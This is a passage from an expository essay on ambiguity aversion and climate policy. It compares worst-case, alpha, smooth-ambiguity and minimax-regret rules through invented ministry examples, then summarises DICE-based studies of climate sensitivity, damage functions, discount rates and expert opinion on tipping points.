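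Higher stakes also do not always lead to stronger climate policy. In the ministry's original table, the worst-case rule selected strong abatement for camps A, B and C, but moderate abatement once camp D, which feared economic ruin, was added. If the ministry trusts D least, D belongs only in the outer set. The ministry then chooses strong abatement when it regards the stakes as modest and moderate abatement when it regards them as high.

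### Whether "high confidence" always means the same

The ministry also needs different author teams to use the confidence terms consistently. If one team writes "medium" where another would write "high" for equally good evidence, a ministry that requires high confidence will ignore the first team's finding and plan for a much wider range. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics found the scales inconsistently applied in the IPCC's fifth report and the distinctions between them unclear, yet the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010.

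The problem is worse when a decision draws on several chapters. Suppose one team finds that low rainfall is likely and another that low temperatures are likely, both with high confidence. In Hill's model, the ministry must then have high confidence in the two statements taken together. It cannot conclude that low rainfall and low temperatures are likely to occur together, because two events that each have a probability of 66% may have a joint probability of only 32%. Even the inference to high confidence in the two statements assumes that both teams meant the same thing by "high".

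Bradley and colleagues consider calibration a major challenge for their proposal. They want a common scale for confidence, comparable to the standard metre, and suggest developing it alongside structured methods for eliciting experts' judgements. Until that scale exists, the model is safest to use within a single chapter, where one team has graded all the findings.

### Small decisions that add up

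Savage's theory requires someone who prefers betting on one event over another to keep that preference when the prize changes. Hill deliberately drops this requirement. Suppose a planner puts the chance of an event at 45–55% with medium confidence and 20–80% with high confidence. For a small prize, she would rather bet on this event than on one with a known 40% chance. For a large prize, she would rather bet on the one with the known chance. This reversal seems defensible when she faces only one of the two choices.

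A difficulty arises when many small decisions make up a large one. Suppose a ministry is responsible for 1,000 towns, each of which will lose 100 points if climate sensitivity is above 5°C. It can insure them for 15 points each. If it considers one town at a time, it uses the medium-confidence set, finds that the expected loss is at most 10 points, and declines. If it considers all the towns together, the stakes are as high as those of the sea barrier, so it uses the high-confidence set. The expected loss could then be as high as 34 points per town, and it insures them all. Its concern about a joint loss is reasonable because climate sensitivity is the same everywhere, so either all the towns will suffer the loss or none will.

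Suppose that after the ministry has insured every town, the insurer offers it 12 points to cancel the cover for one town. The ministry treats this as a small decision and accepts, because 12 points is more than the 10 it could expect to lose. If it accepts the same offer for every town in turn, it ends up with no insurance and 3,000 points poorer than if it had never bought any.

The ministry can avoid this if it measures the stakes by its total exposure, so that it refuses further offers once enough towns have lost their insurance. But then the right choice for one town depends on how many others are insured, so a mayor cannot decide by looking only at her own pumping station. The ministry would have to decide which choices belong to the same decision before it could tell how much confidence each one required.

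## Is ambiguity aversion rational for a policymaker?

The ministry that cancelled its insurance town by town made choices that each looked sensible but together guaranteed a loss. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that every form of ambiguity aversion leads to this sort of trouble (*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, 2008; published in a journal in 2009 as *The ambiguity aversion literature*). They count a decision as rational if the person who made it would not regret it once it was explained to her. Many of the people Ellsberg questioned passed this test when he showed them that they had broken Savage's axioms. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think they would fail it if they also saw what their preferences imply for decisions spread over time.

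### A plan that reverses itself

Their urn examples can be restated using a coastal city and invented figures. The city will face either stronger storms, higher seas or no change. Two expert camps agree that the chance of stronger storms is 40%. The first camp puts the chance of higher seas at 50% and of no change at 10%, while the second puts them at 10% and 50%. The ministry can build a storm gate, which helps only against storms, or a sea wall, which helps only against higher seas. The outcome has a utility of 100 if the city is protected or nothing changes, and 0 otherwise. Before the ministry builds anything, it will learn from a survey whether there is a threat, but not which one.

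The ministry uses the worst-case rule, and when the survey result arrives it updates each camp's probabilities in the standard Bayesian way.

| | First camp | Second camp | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm gate, planning before the survey | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Sea wall, planning before the survey | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Storm gate, after learning of a threat | 44 | 80 | 44 |
| Sea wall, after learning of a threat | 56 | 20 | 20 |

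Before the survey, the ministry plans to build the wall if there is a threat. When the survey shows that there is one, the ministry builds the gate instead. The wall looked safe because it leaves the city unharmed if the seas rise or if nothing changes, and the camps agree that the chance of one or the other is 60%. Once the survey rules out "no change", the wall leaves the city unharmed only if the seas rise, and the camps disagree about how likely that is. But the choice between gate and wall only mattered if there was a threat, so it is odd that learning of one should reverse it.

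The other ambiguity-averse rules can also lead a ministry to reverse its plan. The alpha rule does so if alpha is above 0.75. Under the smooth ambiguity model with equal weights and *k* = 0.1, the wall scores higher before the survey (60 to 57), but the gate scores higher afterwards (49 to 30). A ministry that maximised expected utility with equal weights would favour the gate both times.

A ministry that doesn't foresee its change of mind can end up worse off in every possible future. Suppose it can either order the gate today or give up 2 points to postpone the choice until after the survey. It postpones because it intends to build the wall, which scores 58 after the 2-point deduction. If there is a threat, it builds the gate after all, and if there isn't, it needed neither. In both cases it is 2 points worse off than if it had ordered the gate at once. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three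 ain't bad*, a reply that defends ambiguity-averse choice, agrees that this is irrational.

If the ministry foresees the change, it may prefer to decide without seeing the survey result. Suppose it can order the wall today, for a score of 60. If it waits for the survey, it knows it will choose the gate, which scores only 50 when evaluated today. It would therefore give up as much as 10 points to avoid seeing the result before it decides. Someone who maximises expected utility would never give up anything to avoid free information, because at worst she can ignore it.

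The ministry could instead commit to its plan, but then its choice can depend on money it has already spent. Suppose "no change" is worth 100 only if the ministry pays for a beach resort before the survey, and is otherwise worth 0. Without the resort, the gate scores 40 and the wall 10, so the ministry plans to build the gate. With the resort, it plans to build the wall, as before. If the resort costs 15 points, the ministry buys it, because the wall and resort together score 45 after that cost, which is more than the gate's 40. If the resort costs 25 points, the ministry doesn't buy it. Now suppose there is a threat, so the resort is worthless. A ministry that keeps to its plan builds the wall if the resort cost 15 points and the gate if it cost 25, although the resort no longer matters to the city's protection.

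Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have proposed an updating rule under which the decision-maker keeps to her plan by discarding any priors that would lead her to abandon it. After the same survey result, the ministry would have to discard the second camp's prior if it had bought the resort and keep that prior if it hadn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts.

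### Recursive models

According to Siniscalchi, the most popular solution in applied work comes from the economists Epstein and Schneider. They enlarge or restrict the set of priors until the best plan made in advance is also the best choice later. Their condition, called rectangularity, requires the set to include every combination of one prior's probabilities for what the decision-maker will learn with another prior's probabilities for what follows from it.

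In the coastal example, the first camp puts the chance of a threat at 90% and, if there is one, the chance that it is storms at 44%. The second camp's figures are 50% and 80%. A rectangular set must also contain the two combinations that pair one camp's first figure with the other's second. In one of these, a threat has a 90% chance and is 80% likely to be storms, so the wall leaves the city unharmed only 28% of the time. The lowest scores before the survey are then 50 for the gate and 28 for the wall, so the ministry plans from the start to build the gate and never changes its mind.

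It achieves this by considering two distributions that neither camp proposed. The camps agreed that the chance of stronger storms was 40%, but in the enlarged set it ranges from 22% to 72%. The set also depends on what the ministry expects to learn. If the survey were to reveal only whether storms would get stronger, the original set of two distributions would already be rectangular. This is close to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint that the approach avoids reversals only by ruling out ordinary situations in which they would occur.

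The smooth ambiguity model also has a recursive version, which economists have used with DICE. It calculates a certainty equivalent for what happens after the survey and works backwards. At *k* = 0.1, the coming survey lowers the wall's score from 60 to 43, although both camps still think the wall has a 60% chance of leaving the city unharmed.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim 2026) shows that a decision-maker who follows the worst-case rule may act as though she had enlarged her set of priors, even if she never does so on purpose. Suppose a new policy is equally likely to do harm, with an effect between −3 and −1, or good, with an effect between 1 and 3. Every prior in the set gives an average effect of 0, so approving the policy is as good as rejecting it. Suppose also that a study will reveal whether the policy is harmful or helpful, and the decision-maker judges approval separately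 for each result. Her worst case is −3 if the policy is harmful and 1 if it is helpful, which average −1. No prior in her set gives that average. Lim therefore treats planning in advance as the benchmark. Judging result by result is acceptable only for sets with a particular structure, in which averaging the updated sets gives back the original one.

### Replies to the inconsistency argument

Siniscalchi's title refers to three properties a theory might have: it allows any attitude to ambiguity, it makes each choice depend only on what can still happen, and it ensures that people carry out their plans. A theory can have any two in full but not all three, because the second and third together are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle (with his rule for updating), which people who make Ellsberg's choices violate. On this view, Al-Najjar and Weinstein have shown the drawbacks of giving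 up an axiom rather than a new fault, and these drawbacks differ between models.

Siniscalchi also denies that the ministry dislikes information as such. Information has positive value even under ambiguity, but by waiting for it the ministry loses the chance to commit to the wall. If it could sign a binding contract for the wall now and still publish the survey, it would have no reason to suppress the survey. Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipate this appeal to commitment and distinguish the ministry's case from familiar ones. A smoker may throw away her cigarettes because she can't argue herself out of the craving, and a general may burn his bridges to influence the enemy, but the ministry would be protecting itself from its own way of thinking about uncertainty, which it is free to change.

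Both sides judge a person's choices by whether she would stand by them after reflection. Siniscalchi thinks that if she does, critics who are still embarrassed for her are only expressing their own preferences. That is a reasonable defence of a private gambler but a weaker one of a ministry. If citizens learn that the ministry paid to avoid a survey of their coast, they can fairly ask for a better reason than that officials felt comfortable with the decision.

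Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that the usual models don't explain why Ellsberg's choices are rational, but he doesn't locate the failure in difficulties over time. He doesn't find those decisive, because one could equally say that ambiguity aversion is rational and the difficulties are real. He starts from a decision-maker who ranks one option above another only if it is better under every reasonable prior. Her rankings never reverse in the way the ministry's did, because she updates each prior separately and doesn't use a worst case. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say explicitly that their critique doesn't cover this approach or minimax regret.

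A policymaker still has to choose when the priors disagree. Nehring argues that her choice should be robust, meaning that it should take proper account of each reasonable prior and avoid arbitrariness. He illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager in which Blaise can live a secular life or follow one of many rival faiths.

| | The god of his faith exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
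|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Blaise knows nothing about which god exists, if any. Under the alpha rule with an alpha of 0.5, any single faith scores −1 and the secular life scores −5. But he has no reason to pick one faith over another, so he might as well choose at random. With 40 faiths, a random choice has an expected utility of −10.5 if some god exists and −1 if none does, which is worse than the secular life in both cases. A government that can afford to prepare for only one of 40 speculative disasters is in a similar position if it picks one because of how much it might gain.

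Nehring concludes that the right choice depends on which other options are available, so a chooser should not expect to have one fixed ranking. This dependence was an objection to minimax regret earlier, when adding an unwanted programme changed the ministry's choice, but Nehring thinks it is unavoidable. If the chooser insists on a fixed ranking, she arrives at a form of the worst-case rule, which he calls "semi-rational".

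Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices differently. In everyday life, a person who offers you a bet often knows more than you do or can influence the odds, so it makes sense to be suspicious. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody can tamper with the urn. Nobody can manipulate the climate's sensitivity to a ministry's disadvantage either, so on this account caution about the physics would be a mistake. Caution would be sensible if an expert camp had a financial interest in the decision, but then the ministry should think about that camp's motives and not about ambiguity in general.

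### Whether a belief needs a justification

The main positive case for ambiguity aversion comes from Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*. They point out that Savage's axioms only require a person's choices to be consistent with one another. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy them all, and no evidence will change her mind, because Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero. Gilboa and colleagues think that rationality requires some internal coherence and some connection with the data, and that it is irrational to act as if one had good reasons for a belief when one doesn't.

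Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard programme for newborn babies. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the exact probabilities. Some babies will probably die whatever she decides, and she will have to face their parents. She could satisfy Savage's axioms by choosing a probability arbitrarily and maximising expected utility, but she could not explain to the parents why she chose it. In another example, experts disagree about whether a hostile country will have nuclear weapons within a year. If a probability of 90% favours war and 20% favours peace, Gilboa and colleagues do not think a government can defend going to war by saying that it had to choose some number.

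They see two options for the government. It can keep to a default, such as peace, unless it has good reason to depart from it, or it can plan for the worst case. They admit that neither is perfectly rational, since the first favours the status quo and the second breaks the sure-thing principle. But they claim that expected utility with an arbitrary prior isn't perfectly rational either, so the government has to decide which fault matters less. In *Rejoinder*, their reply to the debate, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) accept that the Bayesian method has no criterion for what makes a belief reasonable.

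*Should climate policy account for ambiguity?* (Heal and Millner, 2015) applies the argument to climate change. It contrasts climate change with election forecasting, where Nate Silver could weight many roughly independent polls by their past accuracy. This justified his single forecast, which did better than any individual poll. The economic models used for climate policy can't be weighted this way, partly because there has been little warming so far to test them against. But Heal and Millner don't think a ministry should wait until every prior favours the same policy. By that standard, the ministry couldn't rank two policies even if 999 of 1,000 plausible distributions favoured one of them.

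Among the ambiguity-averse rules, the justification argument best supports the worst-case rule and the alpha rule, because a ministry can point to the published forecasts as its set of priors. The smooth ambiguity model also needs second-order weights, which may be as hard to justify as a single prior. There is no evidence for a particular value of alpha either, but alpha represents an attitude to ambiguity, so the ministry can defend it as a value judgement.

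### Answering to citizens who trust different camps

A ministry, unlike a gambler, has to explain its choice to people who believe different experts. In the original abatement example, a ministry that follows the worst-case rule can tell all citizens that strong abatement has an expected utility of at least 48, whichever camp they trust. Doing nothing has an expected utility of only 10 according to camp C.

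A citizen who trusts camp A may still object to strong abatement, because by her figures doing nothing would have scored 30 points more, at 100. If the ministry owes each citizen a limit on how much she can complain, it should compare these losses, which are the regrets calculated earlier. The largest loss is 30 points under strong abatement and 12 under moderate abatement. The duty to answer to every camp therefore seems to support minimax regret at least as well as the worst-case rule.

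A more basic conflict arises if the citizens aren't ambiguity averse. Suppose they all share the ministry's utilities, give the three camps equal weight and maximise expected utility. They all prefer moderate abatement, which averages 66, to strong abatement, which averages 60. A ministry that uses the worst-case rule, or the smooth ambiguity model with *k* = 0.05, still chooses strong abatement. This violates the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one option to another if everybody does. The citizens agree about both values and probabilities, so the ministry can't dismiss their unanimity as a misunderstanding. Any ambiguity-averse rule can produce this conflict. Experiments have measured officials' own dislike of ambiguity, but that dislike doesn't resolve the conflict. The ministry needs a reason to think the public shares its caution or would want it to be cautious.

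### Many small public decisions

A government makes thousands of decisions, and experts who are too pessimistic about one may be too optimistic about another. Suppose it is considering 100 projects, each with its own two opposing camps of experts. The pessimistic camp expects a loss of 15 points and the optimistic camp a gain of 25. The government thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right, and that who is right about one project has no bearing on who is right about the others. Each project affects everybody but counts for only a hundredth of the total, so the result for society is the average of the 100 results.

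If the government approves them all, society loses only if the pessimists are right about at least 63 projects, and the chance of that is about 0.6%. In the smooth ambiguity model with *k* = 0.05, a single full-scale project would have a certainty equivalent of −3.7, so the government would reject it. The package of 100 has a certainty equivalent of about 4.9, just below its average of 5. For routine, unrelated decisions of this size, a government with this attitude to ambiguity can behave almost exactly as if it maximised expected utility.

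If the set includes every combination of the camps' views, the worst-case rule allows no such averaging. The government then scores the package as though the pessimists were right all 100 times, and rejects it because the expected loss is 15. The alpha rule gives the package the same score as one full-scale project, 25 − 40*α*, however many projects it contains. The argument therefore counts against the worst-case rule, and against the alpha rule when alpha is high, but not against ambiguity aversion itself.

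The argument is also weak for climate sensitivity because, as with the insured towns, the same camp would be right about every project.

### Spurious unanimity

Respecting what everybody wants is harder when people disagree about values as well as probabilities. Take the payoffs in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025). Two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. Without it, both get 0. With it, Ann gets 30 and Bob gets −70 in one state, while Ann gets −70 and Bob gets 30 in the other. Suppose Ann thinks the first state has an 80% chance and Bob thinks it has a 20% chance. Each then expects to gain 10 points, and both vote for the reform only because each thinks the other will probably lose. But whichever state occurs, they lose 40 points between them.

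People can agree on a policy even though they disagree about both facts and values, because the two disagreements offset each other. Economists call this spurious unanimity, and many conclude that society needn't respect it. It can mislead a ministry that asks each camp which policy it recommends instead of asking only for its probabilities.

Kurata and Nakamura found that unanimity can be spurious even when people have the same beliefs, if those beliefs are sets of probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob both think the chance of the first state could be anything from 20% to 80%, and each prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well at every probability in that range. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform would benefit Ann at 80% and Bob at 20%. Society may still have reason to make that judgement, because an equal-weight average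 of their utilities from the reform is −20 in both states, so the status quo is clearly better for the two of them together.

There is a proof that a society that follows this principle in every case usually has to ignore almost everybody's values. When people's tastes are diverse enough, the society can take account of more than one person's tastes only if those people all have the same single prior. Otherwise one person's tastes must decide everything.

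The solution is to apply the principle only where people have the same tastes over the outcomes concerned. Society can then weigh everyone's values, but for every combination of priors, one from each person's set, its own set must contain some weighted average of them. Suppose Ann's range is 60–80% and Bob's is 20–30%. Society can't settle on 80% alone, because combining Ann's 60% with Bob's 30% requires it to include a value between 30% and 60%. An earlier result by Danan and colleagues, which Kurata and Nakamura build on, imposes the reverse requirement, that every prior in society's set be a weighted average of individual priors.

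If each camp supplies a single distribution, a ministry can satisfy both conditions by using either one blend of those distributions or the set of all blends. These results therefore limit how the ministry may build its set of distributions, but they don't determine whether it should average or plan for the worst.

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025), which begins with experts' conflicting predictions about artificial intelligence, reaches a more troubling result for a planner who fears misspecification. The planner adds up people's utilities and respects their agreement when their tastes coincide, but worries that all their models may be distorted. If she can choose which beliefs to use, she always adopts one individual's and never a blend. A smaller set of beliefs gives her a higher score, and she regards a blend as a statistical artefact with less support than any of the original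 models. Making her keep every possible blend in the set doesn't solve the problem.

Mudekereza shows that a different unanimity condition makes blending possible if people have different tastes, some of them share at least one belief, and each person's set consists of models close to one she favours. The planner then gives more weight to people with narrower sets. This is reasonable if they are confident because they have better evidence, but if they are merely overconfident, the planner's caution leads her to give the most weight to the people she should trust least.

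## Climate calculations: disagreement about climate sensitivity

The earlier sections used invented utilities for the ministry's policies. In their 2010 working paper, Millner and colleagues put the twenty published climate-sensitivity curves into DICE to see how much ambiguity aversion matters with realistic figures. The published version, *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2012), dropped one of the two abatement paths, added a second discount rate, and left out the theoretical example that contained the apparent sign error.

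### Twenty curves and two abatement paths

Millner and colleagues fixed two paths for emission cuts in advance and used DICE to compare each with business as usual, rather than to find the best policy. One path is meant to keep carbon dioxide below 560 parts per million (ppm), twice the pre-industrial level, and the other below 420 ppm. Nordhaus had designed both to meet their targets in a simplified run of DICE, so either path can miss its target when climate sensitivity or damages differ from the values in that run.

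For each path and each climate sensitivity between 1 and 10°C, DICE calculates consumption per person over about two centuries. Each curve assigns probabilities to those sensitivities, which are used to calculate expected utility in every period. Millner and colleagues weight all twenty curves equally because, they say, they cannot tell the better ones from the worse.

Utility is *u*(*c*) = *c*^(1−*η*)/(1 − *η*), where *η* is relative risk aversion, set at 2 in the main runs. The function *φ* has constant relative ambiguity aversion *ξ*, and they take 10 as a representative value. That looks extreme next to a risk aversion of 2, but *ξ* applies to utility and *η* to consumption. If every model predicted consumption exactly, a planner's aversion to differences between the models, measured on the same scale as *η*, would be

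*η* + *ξ*|*η* − 1|,

which is 12 when *η* is 2 and *ξ* is 10.

They measure the benefit of a path by its stationary equivalent, the constant level of consumption per person that would give the same welfare. A gain of 1% means that following the path is as good as raising this constant level by 1%.

### How fast the ambiguity resolves

The calculation also needs an assumption about when people will find out which curve is right. Millner and colleagues use two extremes. In the first, which the working paper calls the reduced form and the article calls resolved ambiguity, everyone learns the answer after one thirty-year period, in 2035. If *U*ₘₜ is the expected utility in period *t* under curve *m*, and *β* is the discount factor, welfare is

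*W* = *U*₀ + *β* *φ*⁻¹( Σₘ *w*ₘ *φ*( *U*ₘ₁ + *β* *U*ₘ₂ + *β*² *U*ₘ₃ + … ) ).

The planner adds up the whole future under each curve and applies *φ* once. In the second, called the recursive form or persistent ambiguity, nobody ever learns anything. The planner starts from the last period and works backwards, applying *φ* each time:

*W* = *U*₀ + *β* *X*₁, where *X*ₜ = *φ*⁻¹( Σₘ *w*ₘ *φ*( *U*ₘₜ + *β* *X*ₜ₊₁ ) ).

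Because *X*ₜ₊₁ is the same for every curve, the planner behaves as if nature chose the correct curve afresh in each period.

Either assumption can give the larger penalty for disagreement, depending on how each model's outcomes vary over time. Suppose there are two equally weighted models, two future periods, no discounting and an exponential *φ* with *k* = 0.02. If one model gives 100 in both periods and the other gives 60 in both, the average total is 160. The resolved measure gives 145.5 and the persistent measure gives 152.2, because the persistent measure allows a bad period under one model to be followed by a good period under the other. If each model instead gives 100 in one period and 60 in the other, but in opposite order, both totals are 160. The resolved measure then gives 160, with no penalty, while the persistent measure still gives 152.2.

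Millner and colleagues treat the two measures as bounds, on the reasonable but unproved assumption that gradual learning would give a result between them. The measures are almost indistinguishable with DICE's own damage function but differ visibly with steeper damages. In that case, which one gives the larger gain from abatement depends on *η*.

### Mild and steep damages

DICE's damage function is fairly flat, with warming of 2.5°C costing 1.7% of output and warming of 5°C costing 6.5%. The economist Martin Weitzman thought the 5°C figure remarkably low and proposed a function with the same loss at 2.5°C but losses of 9% at 4°C and 25% at 5°C. The table shows the gains over business as usual, with *η* at 2 and a utility discount rate of 0.1% a year. The DICE rows use the persistent measure, and their middle figures are interpolated because the relationship is nearly linear.

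| Damages | Path | *ξ* = 0 | *ξ* = 10 | *ξ* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 560 ppm | 0.63% | about 0.66% | 0.76% |
| DICE | 420 ppm | 0.09% | about 0.12% | 0.25% |
| Weitzman | 560 ppm | about 20% | about 45% | not reported |

With DICE damages, even extreme ambiguity aversion adds less than 0.2 percentage points to either gain. It raises the stricter path's gain by a larger proportion, but that gain never exceeds the looser path's. With Weitzman's damages, a *ξ* of 10 more than doubles the gain. Millner and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion then matters about as much as *η*, at utility discount rates of both 0.1% and 1.5%.

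A one-period example shows why the steepness of the damage function matters. Suppose that two models are equally likely, and that one predicts no damage and the other predicts 5°C of warming. With DICE damages, consumption is 100 under the first model and 93.5 under the second. A planner with an *η* of 2 and no ambiguity aversion would value this prospect the same as a certain consumption of 96.6. Ambiguity aversion with a *ξ* of 10 lowers this certainty equivalent to 96.1. With Weitzman's damages, consumption is 100 or 75, and the same ambiguity aversion lowers the certainty equivalent from 85.7 to 79.6. The loss at 5°C is about four times as large as with DICE damages, but the reduction from ambiguity aversion is more than eleven times as large.

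The result therefore depends mainly on the upper tails of the curves, where warming is severe. Scientists had published all twenty curves by 2009. The IPCC's 2021 assessment drew on more evidence and gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. A calculation based on that assessment could give a smaller effect if it put less probability on extreme sensitivities.

The choice of damage function also matters far more than the attitude to ambiguity. Replacing DICE's function with Weitzman's raises the gain from the 560 ppm path roughly thirtyfold, with no ambiguity aversion. Yet each calculation treats the damage function as known, so the set of priors excludes the larger disagreement about damages. Millner and colleagues excluded it because they had no credible probability distributions for damages. They expect that including it would strengthen the case for abatement.

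### Ambiguity aversion and the discount rate

The benefits of abatement arrive mostly in the distant future, so their present value depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a planner marks down future consumption. Traeger, and separately Gollier and Gierlinger, worked out how ambiguity aversion changes this rate. They assume that consumption growth is normally distributed with variance *σ*² within each model, and that the models' average growth rates are themselves normally distributed around *μ* with variance *σ*₀². The discount rate is then

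*ρ* = *δ* + *ημ* − ½*η*²(*σ*² + *σ*₀²) − ½*ξ*|1 − *η*²|*σ*₀².

The first term, *δ*, is the utility discount rate. The second reflects that people who will be richer need extra consumption less. The third lowers the rate because growth is uncertain, and the fourth lowers it further because the models disagree and the planner dislikes that disagreement.

For example, let *δ* be 0.1%, *μ* 1.5%, *η* 2, and both standard deviations 2%. Without ambiguity aversion, the discount rate is 2.94%, and a loss of $1,000 in a hundred years counts as $55 today. A *ξ* of 10 reduces the rate to 2.34%, and the same loss counts as $99. A carbon price based on such losses would rise accordingly.

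With DICE damages, the models disagree far less than this. In Millner and colleagues' simulations, the variance of growth between models is always less than a millionth of mean growth, which is at most about 2% a year. The formula then implies that a *ξ* of 10 lowers the discount rate by less than 0.00003 percentage points. Weitzman's damages multiply the spread in the twenty-second century by 10 to 100. The formula is only a rough guide to that case because growth in the simulations is not normally distributed.

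When *η* is 1, the last term is zero for any *ξ*, and the simulations likewise show no effect of ambiguity aversion, even with steep damages. This is because aversion to differences between models was given earlier as *η* + *ξ*|*η* − 1|, which equals 1 for any *ξ* when *η* = 1. This form of *φ* therefore adds no caution in that case.

The effect disappears when *η* is 1 because of the chosen function, and this result would not carry over to other functions. With the exponential *φ*, a planner whose *η* was 1 would still respond to disagreement, because her aversion to differences between models would be 1 + *k*. The simulations therefore do not show that a society with a risk aversion of 1 could ignore its scientists' disputes. Even with the chosen function, the effect reappears and grows once *η* rises above 1.

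### Learning without changing course

Fixing the paths in advance makes the calculation manageable. With full learning, a planner would have to update 59 quantities: two numbers describing each of the twenty curves, and the nineteen independent weights. Millner and colleagues also defend fixed paths because politics may prevent governments from following the ideal path.

But evaluating a fixed emissions path shows only whether that path is better than business as usual. It doesn't show how much further an ambiguity-averse government should cut emissions, or what carbon price it should set. Even in the resolved case, the government learns in 2035 which curve is right but doesn't change its emissions path in response.

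This can exaggerate the effect of ambiguity. Suppose two models are equally likely. If the government can never change course, waiting has a utility of 100 under the mild model and 40 under the severe one, while early abatement has a utility of 80 under both. Now suppose the government can change course once it learns which model is right. If it has waited and the severe model is right, it starts cutting emissions late and gets 65. If it has abated and the mild model is right, it relaxes the cuts and gets 90. The table compares the two cases, using the exponential *φ* with *k* = 0.02.

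| | Waiting | Early abatement | Gain from abatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed course, no ambiguity aversion | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Fixed course, *k* = 0.02 | 61.5 | 80 | 18.5 |
| Can change course, no ambiguity aversion | 82.5 | 85 | 2.5 |
| Can change course, *k* = 0.02 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 5.2 |

Being able to start abatement later reduces both the gain from early abatement and the amount that ambiguity aversion adds to it, from 8.5 points to less than 3. How much this matters for the climate depends on how well late abatement works. If the severe model's damage is already unavoidable by the time scientists identify that model as correct, waiting still gives 40 and the fixed-path comparison is more accurate.

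### Worst cases and regret when sceptics may be right

Other economists have calculated policies, including carbon prices, under the rules that need no weights. In *Climate Policies under Climate Model Uncertainty*, Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017) combined one model of the world economy with the climate components of DICE, FUND and PAGE. They added a fourth component for climate sceptics, in which burning fossil fuel has no effect on temperature. They thought a policymaker should take account of the sceptics' view because it was influential, whether or not it was correct.

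They first found the best policy for each climate model. The table shows their prices in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, converted from dollars per tonne of carbon.

| Climate model | Peak warming with high emissions | Best initial carbon price | Total emissions under that policy (billion tonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.4°C | $21 | 401 |
| FUND | 4.7°C | $14 | 546 |
| PAGE | 4.3°C | $13 | 581 |
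| Sceptics | 0.9°C | $0 | 1,094 |

They then tested each policy in the other three models. The worst-case rule selects DICE's policy. The sceptics' model does not affect this choice, because every policy does best in a world without damage from warming, so that model is never a policy's worst case. A planner who looked only at the best case would set no carbon price. Minimax regret selects either PAGE's policy or FUND's, depending on whether the sceptics' model is included.

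Under minimax regret, including the sceptics seems to change the carbon price by only about a dollar. This may be because the planner can choose only among four policies, each ideal for one model. Suppose regret rises with the square of the distance from the right price, at the same rate in every model. The price with the smallest maximum regret is then halfway between the extremes, about $10 with the sceptics and $17 without them. The nearest available prices are PAGE's $13 with the sceptics and FUND's $14 without them. If the planner could choose any price, including the sceptics would lower it by about 40%.

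The degrees of membership that Dominitz and Manski proposed in 2026 would soften this choice. On the same assumption about regret, sceptics with a membership of 0.1 would lower the price only from $17 to about $16, and those with a membership below about 0.06 would not change it.

The study has limited bearing on disagreement about climate sensitivity because its three mainstream models use almost the same value, 2.9°C in DICE and 3°C in FUND and PAGE. The models differ in how fast carbon leaves the atmosphere and how fast the planet warms, and each gives a single prediction without probabilities. Rezai and van der Ploeg also set emissions of other greenhouse gases to zero in FUND and PAGE, which lowered those models' carbon prices. They expect that including these gases would bring the FUND and PAGE policies into line with DICE's. The worst-case rule's higher carbon price, $21 against $13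 or $14, may therefore result largely from this simplification. Their method is more useful than their prices, which they present as illustrations.

### Regret with six climate models and seven discount rates

*Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) applied minimax regret to six prominent climate models. The planner aims to minimise the total cost of abatement and climate damage, and chooses among six abatement paths, each ideal under one model. Her regret is the extra cost of having picked the wrong path.

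In the later version, DeCanio and colleagues added disagreement about the discount rate, which can be any whole percentage from 1% to 7%. This gives 42 combinations of model and rate. The planner chooses among 43 policies, one that is ideal for each combination and one with no abatement. The analysis points to a rate of 2%. For most of the weights they tried for costs and damages, the chosen policy keeps warming below 2°C relative to 1900–10.

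One would expect a rate near the bottom of the range when regret is measured in present value. If too little abatement causes a loss of $1 billion a year forever, that loss has a present value of $100 billion at a rate of 1% but only $14 billion at 7%. Needless spending today has the same present value at every rate. The largest regrets therefore tend to occur when the right rate is low and the planner has done too little.

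A planner could instead convert each loss into an equivalent yearly payment. The $1 billion a year would then count the same at both rates, while $10 billion of needless spending today would count as $0.1 billion a year at 1% and $0.7 billion at 7%. This doesn't change which path is ideal at any rate, but it gives the high rates more influence on the final choice.

Present value is a natural measure if the dispute is about how fast the economy will grow, because everyone can compare costs in today's money. But DeCanio and colleagues' range also covers ethical disagreement about how much future generations should count, and for that disagreement the choice of unit partly determines which ethical view prevails.

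Their planner also commits to a whole path at the start and never revises it. Like the twenty-curve calculation, the study therefore leaves out what a government could gain by adjusting its policy as scientists learn which models are wrong.

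## Climate calculations: disagreement about damages and tipping points

Climate sensitivity determines how much the world will warm, but a government also needs to know what harm the warming will do. Some of that harm may come from tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly. Nobody has observed such a change in recent history, so economists who include one in their calculations have to ask experts how likely it is.

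### Expert opinion on the Atlantic circulation

Berger and colleagues' study most closely resembles the situation of a ministry with a table of expert camps, because each prior is one scientist's opinion. They study a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the current that carries heat from the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere towards the North Atlantic. A collapse could raise the sea level there by as much as a metre and reduce harvests and water supplies.

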